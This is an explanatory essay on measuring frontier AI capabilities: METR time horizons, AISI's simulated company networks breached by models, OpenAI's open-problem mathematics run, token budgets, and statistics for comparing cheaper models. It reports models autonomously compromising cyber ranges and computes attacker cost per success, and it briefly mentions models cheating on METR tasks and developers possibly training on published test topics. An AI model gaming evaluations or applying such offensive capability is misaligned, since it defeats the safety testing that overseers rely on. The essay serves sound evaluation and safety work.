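Coverage of shorter tasks is thin too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. METR had published the topics of those tasks, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. A time horizon describes a model's performance on a particular set of tasks, so changing the set can also change the estimated trend. With the January collection, METR's estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%.

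METR's log of new estimates ends on 8 May 2026, and by early October no later model had a reliable estimate. METR (2026) published several figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but considered none of them robust, because they depended on how it counted cheating. Internal models had reached the limit of the scale even earlier. According to a METR report on February and March 2026, cited by Metavert, companies' best internal models probably had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for the best public model.

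Some forecasters fill the gap by converting other scores into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, describes one such estimate, which is based on Anthropic's own capability index and gives the strongest available models 30 to 40 hours. The conversion assumes that a relationship seen in weaker models continues beyond the measured range, but Naam doubts that it does. Using data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons forecasters project from general capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some difference is expected because company researchers know their projects and METR's contractors don't, but METR measured only a 5- to 18-fold difference. The projections may be too high, or real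 research may be harder for models in ways that tidy, automatically scored tasks leave out. Kwa and colleagues did find that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

Tests could use tasks that take people weeks, but few skilled programmers will take that long off to be timed, and paying them is costly. METR has also tried measures with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which a model and human experts get the same improvement for their money. The model is cheaper only below that amount. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which OpenAI's long-running internal model had found a better training schedule. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimate to calculate that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then let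 six models spend up to $10,000 per run on an already highly tuned version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was noise. A test like this won't saturate as long as somebody can still make the program faster, but it covers only one contest, and the human cost is a rough guess.

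Between August and October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal records, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate measures the speed of progress, not how long a task the newest model can do. METR also warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement.

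### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is hard because an attack requires many successful steps in sequence. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could not retry, it would complete all of them only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so 72% of the time. Two models with similar success rates on single exercises can therefore have very different success rates on a range. In practice, a model can go back and try something else, so the range also tests how well it recovers from mistakes.

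On The Last Ones, AISI can also count how many steps each attempt completes. Opus 4.6 never finished, but its average of 16 steps out of 32 is far more informative than a score of zero. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint that AISI received later finished six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which no model had done before. The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower had revealed little about how well it could handle industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

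*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that both ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and built a harder range.

AISI spent five months on the new range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulation of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors for intrusions. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The model starts without login details and has to gain administrative control of the research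 section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that goal.

AISI also did not deliberately build a way into the range. This makes the test more realistic, but AISI could not know in advance whether the range had a solution. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was impossible to break. Once one model succeeds, the range is known to be solvable, so other models' failures are evidence about their abilities. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but two did the first time AISI used it.

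| Range | Model | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
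| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short. Twelve successes out of twelve don't establish a success rate of 100%, since a model with a true rate of 78% would also succeed in all twelve about one time in 20. Still, the range is saturated for these two models, so their success counts can't show which is better, but time and cost can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

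Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real, well-defended network. The models ran without their safeguards. Security software was active, but no person or AI watched for the attack or responded to it. AISI switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The most serious flaw was a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside. The network was also unlike most companies' systems because it was small and had no cloud services or real users, though this did not necessarily make it easier to attack.

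AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner could all improve on them. This claim concerns what the models can do on a network like this one, so the range could still be too easy in other respects. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, though he did not take the test as proof that a model could beat a capable security team. Many British company networks have weaker security than an expert would recommend. In the next version, AISI plans to tighten the isolation, test models starting both inside and outside the network, and include models from other companies.

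Some hacking tests are still too hard for the strongest models to complete. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, so results at that level don't yet distinguish them. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to what a model finds difficult. A designer who wants a harder test can't simply choose tasks that look harder to people.

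### Problems nobody has solved

Open problems in mathematics have no known solutions for a model to have memorised, and very hard ones will not run out soon. Grading is possible because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Some proofs can be written in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program verify every step.

OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics run can be read as a test, though the company did not present it as a benchmark. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, a little over 9% of the total. The Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers had checkable proof code. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts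 on 7 October because of a sign error.

The run measures how often a model produces new mathematics when nobody guides it, which no benchmark with known answers can do. A proof that a mathematician and a model find together shows only what the two can do jointly. Using one prompt per problem leaves little room for a person to supply the key idea. OpenAI also counted all the problems it had tried, so the result is a rate rather than a selection of successes.

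The success rate is hard to interpret without the list of problems. If a company picked 4,000 problems that specialists consider nearly within reach, solving 9% of them would be a modest result, but it would be astonishing if they were famous problems that had resisted decades of work. If staff had already tried some problems with an earlier model and kept those that looked promising, the rate would overstate the model's ability on open problems in general. Drawing problems at random from a published list that is fixed before the run would avoid this.

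"Solutions or progress" also combines different achievements, so a full proof and a slightly better bound each add one to the total of 372. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but nobody knows how long people would need for an unsolved problem. How long a problem has been open is a poor substitute, since some stay open for 40 years mainly because few people have worked on them. Weighting the count by difficulty would require specialists to rate the problems, preferably before seeing which ones the model had solved.

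Proof code settles whether an argument is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, since a program can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Proof code also doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting. A listed problem may have a forgotten solution in an old paper, and a model that finds it has shown skill at searching, which is useful but different from solving the problem. For papers without proof code, mathematicians have to read the argument. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a very low number, though it counts only the errors found within a day.

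The roughly 3,600 other problems are less informative than the 372. A model may have failed because the problem was too hard for it, or because it needed more than one prompt and a limited amount of computation. Some problems may have no proof or disproof of the kind the question asks for. Failures on Zero Energy were similarly hard to interpret until a model completed it.

The total also does not measure how much the unreleased model added to what was already available. If a public model could have solved 300 of the 372 problems with the same prompts and computation, the unreleased model added 72 solutions, but if the public model could have solved only ten, it added 362. This comparison is easiest to make before the proofs are published. Afterwards, a model with web access can look them up and later models may learn them in training, so the solved problems no longer test whether a model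 can discover a proof itself.

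## How much computation should a model get during a test?

OpenAI's internal model might have solved some of the roughly 3,600 mathematics problems it left without a result if it had been given ten times as many tokens. Failures on other tests may also be due to too few tokens, because an attempt ends when its token budget runs out, even if the model is close to an answer.

The budget can also change which of two models looks stronger. For example, one model might solve 40% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt and 45% with 50 million, while another solves 30% and 60% with those budgets. A score therefore describes a model only at a particular budget, and a curve showing the score at every budget is more complete.

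### Reading a curve

Evaluators usually draw these curves on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add a little over five points. The first doubling would use 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and a doubling from 25 to 50 million would use 25 million extra.

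One set of long attempts is enough to plot the whole curve of success rate against token budget. If a model solves a task after 6 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at every larger one. METR (2026) warns that this shortcut assumes the model works the same way whatever its limit. A model that knows its budget may plan differently depending on how large it is. METR considers the size of this effect unclear.

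Computation budgets attracted wide attention in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a costly configuration of an early version of OpenAI's o3. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay on o3 and its predecessor o1, lists o3's scores as 88% on ARC-AGI, the first version of ARC's puzzle test, and 25% on FrontierMath. It argues that using more computation while a model runs had become a reliable way to improve results. GPT-6 Astra now gets nearly full marks on the hardest level of FrontierMath and, with the adapter made for OpenAI's models, on ARC-AGI-3.

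Higher spending no longer reliably goes with higher scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six effort settings, which control how hard the model thinks. Without the adapter, the highest setting scored 62.7% and cost $26,098, while the "low" setting scored 17.5% and cost $38,166. With the adapter, every setting scored above 96% and cost less than $24,000. A model that thinks harder about each move may need fewer moves, so an effort setting is a poor substitute for a count of the tokens or money a model used.

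### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

AISI has measured such curves for 12 frontier models. The main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, from May 2025 to March 2026. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), HealthBench (replies to medical conversations) and FrontierMath. The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, with ten models on 71 short tasks and five models on the cyber range The Last Ones.

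The token limits ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. No model in the study could process that much text at once, so in the main experiment the scaffold replaced older material with the model's own summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended early if the model kept repeating itself. Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback, in which it was told only that its answer had been saved, and five with feedback, in which it was also told whether the answer was right. The hacking tests included only attempts with feedback.

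The table shows the average improvement on the main benchmarks when the budget rose from the usual maximum in published tests to AISI's limit. The last column shows that improvement per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
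| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column suggests that larger budgets could still raise Terminal-Bench scores, although McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond usual budgets. AISI's limit on Terminal-Bench was only 1.4 times the usual one, and the score was still climbing almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. The researchers called a curve flat if its final doubling of tokens added points at a rate below one per tenfold increase, and by that rule all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the token limit. The usual budget is also uncertain, because Terminal-Bench limits minutes instead of tokens and the researchers had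 to convert one into the other. Their estimates range from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens.

All ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from July, reports that models solved about 8% of these tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed up to 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at the budget limit. The other two had leveled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the most it could do, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

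On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, scores for five of the six models flattened somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro had no clear pattern, perhaps because its average slope was almost exactly the researchers' threshold for calling a curve flat.

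The spread around these averages is wide, about 11 points either way on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result is less reliable because AISI used only the 12 published problems. Each is worth more than eight points, so the average gain is equivalent to solving fewer than one and a half more problems. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training.

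On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where a model can check its work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack, and a model replying to a patient has no such test to run. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the older model that graded the replies may have failed to recognise better ones.

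Larger budgets helped newer models more than older ones. To find out why, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two of its attempts succeeded. Newer models could reach more tasks on every benchmark compared, and they succeeded more consistently on all but HealthBench. They clearly needed fewer tokens on only four of six benchmarks for tasks they could already do. Newer models mainly became able to do harder tasks, so a small fixed budget hides more of their progress with each generation. It would have captured much of that progress if they had mainly come to use fewer tokens. According to AISI, newer models still do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

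### What feedback adds

A large budget helps partly because it lets a model answer again. On average, later answers raised the share of tasks solved by between 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it was 16 with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on final success on the other three benchmarks.

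A model has little way to find its own mistakes on expert questions, so telling it that an answer is wrong gives it a reason to try something else. Without feedback, 98% of attempts at Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. A bigger token budget would have done almost nothing for those attempts. On Terminal-Bench, however, about a third of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

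Whether a test should include feedback depends on the use it is meant to represent. An attacker trying to break into a server can see whether the attempt worked, and a mathematician with a proof checker can see whether a proof is valid. Someone who asks a model for medical advice usually has no comparable way to check the answer. For such open-ended work, a score obtained with feedback overstates how well the model would perform for a user.

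The scoring rule can also inflate scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer in an attempt was right, even when the model had no feedback showing which one was right. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often gave a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one.

### One long attempt or several short ones

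An evaluator who allots 10 million tokens to a task can allow one attempt of 10 million or ten attempts of 1 million each. If a short attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if the task takes at least 2 million tokens, all ten will fail. Short attempts give a model more chances to start well, and a long one lets it finish more work and recover from mistakes.

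McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at equal total cost. Using ten short attempts raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench, with a pass mark set at the median score, from 50% to 78%. More computation could therefore improve results on HealthBench, but only if models used it to start afresh. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was about three points and appeared only when the total budget was close to the limit. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

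These comparisons count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts is right, but in real use somebody has to pick the right one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of picking. Five low-cost models each wrote three candidate programs for each of 100 programming problems. When the same model read its three programs and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the researchers instead took the candidate that passed the most of the problem's published examples, 453 were correct. Some of the difference came from a software failure, because the models' choosing step sometimes returned nothing. Using the first available program in those cases would have saved 61 submissions.

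The best arrangement can lie between one long attempt and many short ones. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems that have no perfect answer, such as making a program faster. They compared the agents' progress with starting over repeatedly and keeping the best result. Among eleven independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of any ten beats the remaining one 10 times out of 11. On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, odds of ten to one correspond to a difference of 400 points. Starting over therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

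Several agents at first improved faster than that, but at the largest budgets all of them were improving more slowly on the pooled problems. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of direct comparisons. A test that gives an agent one very long session may therefore understate what it could achieve with the same tokens divided among a few sessions. In a programming contest that ran for days, the best human contestants kept improving after the agents had levelled off, and overtook them. Liu and colleagues infer that people learn about a problem as they work on it in a way that the agents do not.

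### Why long tasks need more tokens

AISI's follow-up compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. It covers 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's hacking tasks. The relationship is a power law:

tokens = c · tᵇ

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, c is a constant, and b is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7.

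For example, we can take the constant from The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extrapolating in both directions from these two numbers gives the middle two columns below. The last column gives the round figures in AISI's own post.

| Human time | Tokens if b = 1.0 | Tokens if b = 0.7 | AISI's round figure |
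|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25,000 | 210,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 1.5 million | 3.7 million | millions |
| 20 hours | 30 million | 30 million | none given |
| 40-hour week | 60 million | 49 million | billions |

The round figures rise much more steeply than the power law allows. From a minute to an hour, the time increases 60-fold while the tokens increase about 1,000-fold, from thousands to millions, which implies an exponent of about 1.7 (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 60). The step from an hour to a 40-hour week implies about 1.9. Reading "thousands" loosely barely narrows the gap, because with an exponent of 1, a one-minute task would have to use more than 400,000 tokens for a week's work to use a billion.

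The figure for a week may come from elsewhere. AISI's post also mentions MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One model used up to a billion tokens in that test on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Either token use rises faster for very long tasks or the round figures are too imprecise for planning. For tasks of up to a day or so, the fitted exponent is the better guide.

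Even that guide can be far off for a single model. Mythos Preview completed all of AISI's hacking tasks longer than eight hours with at most 2.5 million tokens each, while the example above implies at least 12 million. AISI acknowledges that the token requirement may change as models improve. The cyber range may also need more tokens per hour of human work than the short tasks do.

Other researchers have found both a similar power law and a much weaker connection. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares token use with the times of the five fastest people on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. For GPT-5.4, the exponent was 0.64, slightly below AISI's range, and human time accounted for about half of the variation. The analysis left out puzzles the model solved less than half the time, so it provides little evidence about the hardest ones.

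*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest rank correlation of 0.32 (1 would be a perfect match) between experts' difficulty ratings and the number of tokens coding agents used. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Some weakening of the correlation is expected because the ratings were in broad bands and the study counted the tokens agents used, not the fewest they could have used. Human time can help an evaluator set a token budget for a whole collection of tasks, but it is a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on any one task.

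### How the budget changes the trend

Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the strongest models' horizon on short hacking tasks, measured at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For another recent model, the same increase raised the estimate from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

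The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released in the year before the study, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double every 2.9 months. A government planning around the first figure would expect horizons to grow about sixfold in a year, compared with about 17-fold under the second.

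The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest task in AISI's collection takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in it. In May, AISI could not calculate a horizon at all without the small limit. The July estimate uses a statistical method that restrains extreme results, which makes a figure possible but more dependent on the method. A 2-hour horizon at 2.5 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's success rate of nearly 100% on the longest tasks with the same number of tokens.

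### Which budget should a safety test use?

The AI researcher Noam Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that single scores hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes that developers report how performance changes with computation and revise their safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high budgets. Deciding what is realistic is difficult because a company searching for a new drug and a teenager experimenting with malware would spend very different amounts on the same model.

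A test of an internal model should allow at least as much computation as the developer's own staff use. If staff let a model work for a week on a billion tokens, a test that stops at 10 million is weak evidence of what it could do inside the company. For a model that thieves might steal or that outsiders can use, the relevant budget is what a capable attacker would pay. That amount can be large if the target is valuable, and it buys more computation as token prices fall. A result that only a rich organisation could reproduce today therefore gives early warning of what others will be able to afford later.

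Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI's example, the model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and 167 million at the higher one, so an attacker with many similar targets would do better with short attempts. Cost per success usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. AISI recommends finding the lowest point, which is a sensible budget for estimating what typical attacks would cost. But a safety test that stopped there could miss the few tasks that only a very long attempt can solve.

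Small budgets are also useful. A result at 2.5 million tokens is closer to what a poorly funded criminal could do, and it represents far more potential misusers than a result at 100 million. AISI has also kept its 2.5-million-token limit to compare new models with old ones. METR adds that a limit can separate models that would all pass with more tokens, but limits are already becoming less useful for this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's short suite, even under the limit.

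Extra tokens improve results only a little on some kinds of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares AI agents on attacking and defending computer systems. Larger token budgets helped with attacks, but on a defensive benchmark Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. The study of coding agents likewise found that accuracy did not rise steadily with token use, and heavy use can be a sign that a model is not making progress.

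An evaluator can usually give a model a large budget and still compare the result with older scores, by taking the model's score at 2.5 million tokens from the longer attempt. METR's warning about models that know their limit applies to this comparison. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of scores against budget and comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets. They surveyed 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, including system cards, announcements and leaderboards, and 42 did not give a token budget.

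### Can cheaper runs replace long ones?

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets". It would raise the token budget until a model stops solving new tasks, and treat any smaller budget as too low to support a conclusion about what the model cannot do. For example, if a model solves no new tasks between 20 and 50 million tokens, 20 million might be enough for that model and that set of tasks. The next model would need its own check, since newer models keep improving at larger budgets.

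A model's score can also level off temporarily as it gets more computation because of a gap in the test. If the test contains many two-hour tasks and many 30-hour tasks but nothing in between, a model may solve the shorter tasks, make no progress for a while, and then start solving the longer ones. An evaluator who stopped during the plateau would mistake the gap for a limit of the model. Including tasks of every length makes this mistake less likely.

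Forecasting from short attempts could save more computation. A model's success rate across a collection of tasks rises smoothly with the token budget, but Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that a model tends to solve any given task within a fairly narrow range of token counts, measured on a logarithmic scale. The overall curve looks smooth because this range differs between tasks. By modelling each task separately, the researchers could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation uses five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, or as many as 27 billion tokens in total.

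Ranking two models is easier than predicting the most that either can do. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to do, and those results matter most in a safety test. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing their compute budgets and use forecasts alongside the long runs.

Measuring performance more precisely takes more computation. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studies a simple case in which a model writes several answers and a checking program keeps the best. Someone who picks a budget after looking at the curve of scores against budgets needs every point on it to be accurate at once. For 100 questions and 64 budgets, a standard design needs 192,000 answers to get every point within about three percentage points with 95% confidence. Many of those answers are needed because the scores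 depend on which questions were chosen for the benchmark. An evaluator who cares only about a fixed list of questions can avoid this source of uncertainty by testing the model repeatedly on every question in the list. One attempt at a long hacking task can use 50 million tokens, so even a much smaller design would be infeasible. Evaluators of such tasks therefore have to accept wide margins of error at the budgets where the strongest models differ most.

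## How can one tell whether cheaper models really fail?

The claim that only the strongest model can do a task needs evidence that other models fail at it. The comparison is usually with a cheaper model, meaning a smaller, older or open-weight one that costs much less to run. If the cheaper model can do the same work, attackers don't need the frontier model, and the developer gains little safety by restricting it. But a cheaper model may also fail because it got fewer attempts, a smaller budget or a worse scaffold than the frontier model.

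### What has to match

A fair comparison gives both models the same tasks, tools and hints, and scores their answers the same way. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, has published two comparisons that don't meet this standard. Both cover IDOR, a common flaw that lets a website user open somebody else's records by changing an ID number. In June 2026, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude. Semgrep used the same applications, prompt and scoring for every model but changed the scaffold along with the model, so either could explain the result.

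In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranked Anthropic's Mythos 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better. But an AI judge graded Mythos while a fixed matching rule graded the others, and Mythos was set up to look for many kinds of flaw, not just insecure direct object references (IDOR). Semgrep discloses these differences, but the ranking doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the models.

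A comparison can give two models equal tokens or equal money. *AI agents vs code vulnerabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison with equal tokens shows which model uses them better. With equal money, Opus 4.6 gets five times as many tokens, and the result shows which model a buyer or an attacker should choose. Someone who claims that the cheaper model can't do a task should give it at least equal money, because with equal tokens it would spend only a fifth as much as the more expensive model.

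### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a cheaper model fails a task in all ten attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 5% takes 59 straight failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. In the March 2026 study of hacking tasks by AISI and Irregular, AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10. At that price, 59 attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $59,000 per model.

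Even when the stronger model sometimes succeeds and the weaker one never does, the difference may be due to luck. On the cyber range The Last Ones, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none. If the two models were equally good, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 20 attempts. All three belong to Mythos Preview in 120 of the 1,140 possible combinations, a probability of about 0.105, which is too high to rule out luck. With twice as many attempts and the same success rates, the probability would be about 0.01. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which gives a probability of about 0.005 when compared with the same ten failures by Opus 4.6.

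These calculations apply to a task chosen in advance. Suppose two models both succeed 15% of the time on each of 50 tasks, and an evaluator runs each model ten times per task. On average, the first model will succeed at least three times and the second will never succeed on about two of the tasks. An evaluator who picks out those two tasks afterwards would seem to have found something only the first model can do.

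### Comparing the cost of a success

A low success rate matters less if attempts are cheap. Irregular warns that a low rate can look reassuring even when repeated attempts make the capability economically viable. In a hypothetical example, a stronger model succeeds 30% of the time at $100 an attempt, so each success costs about $333 on average. A cheaper model succeeds 2% of the time at $2 an attempt, or $100 per success. A test with ten attempts per model would probably miss this difference, because the cheaper model would fail all ten about 82% of the time. For the $1,000 spent on the stronger model's ten attempts, the cheaper model could make 500 attempts and average ten successes.

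This works only if somebody can recognise a success. The cheaper model produces an average of 50 answers for each good one, and the stronger model produces between three and four. If checking an answer costs v dollars, a success costs (2 + v)/0.02 dollars with the cheaper model and (100 + v)/0.30 dollars with the stronger one. Both come to $350 when checking costs $5. If checking costs $10, a success costs $600 with the cheaper model and about $367 with the stronger one. A program that checks proofs or passwords costs almost nothing to run, but a security expert's time can easily cost more than running the model.

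The cheaper model must also have some chance of solving the task in question. A 2% average success rate over 50 tasks could mean that it always solves one and never solves the other 49, in which case more attempts would not solve any more tasks.

### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and browsers. Under Project Glasswing, the company let organisations that maintain important software use the model for defensive security work only. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Part of the case for restricting the model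 was that earlier models could not do the same things.

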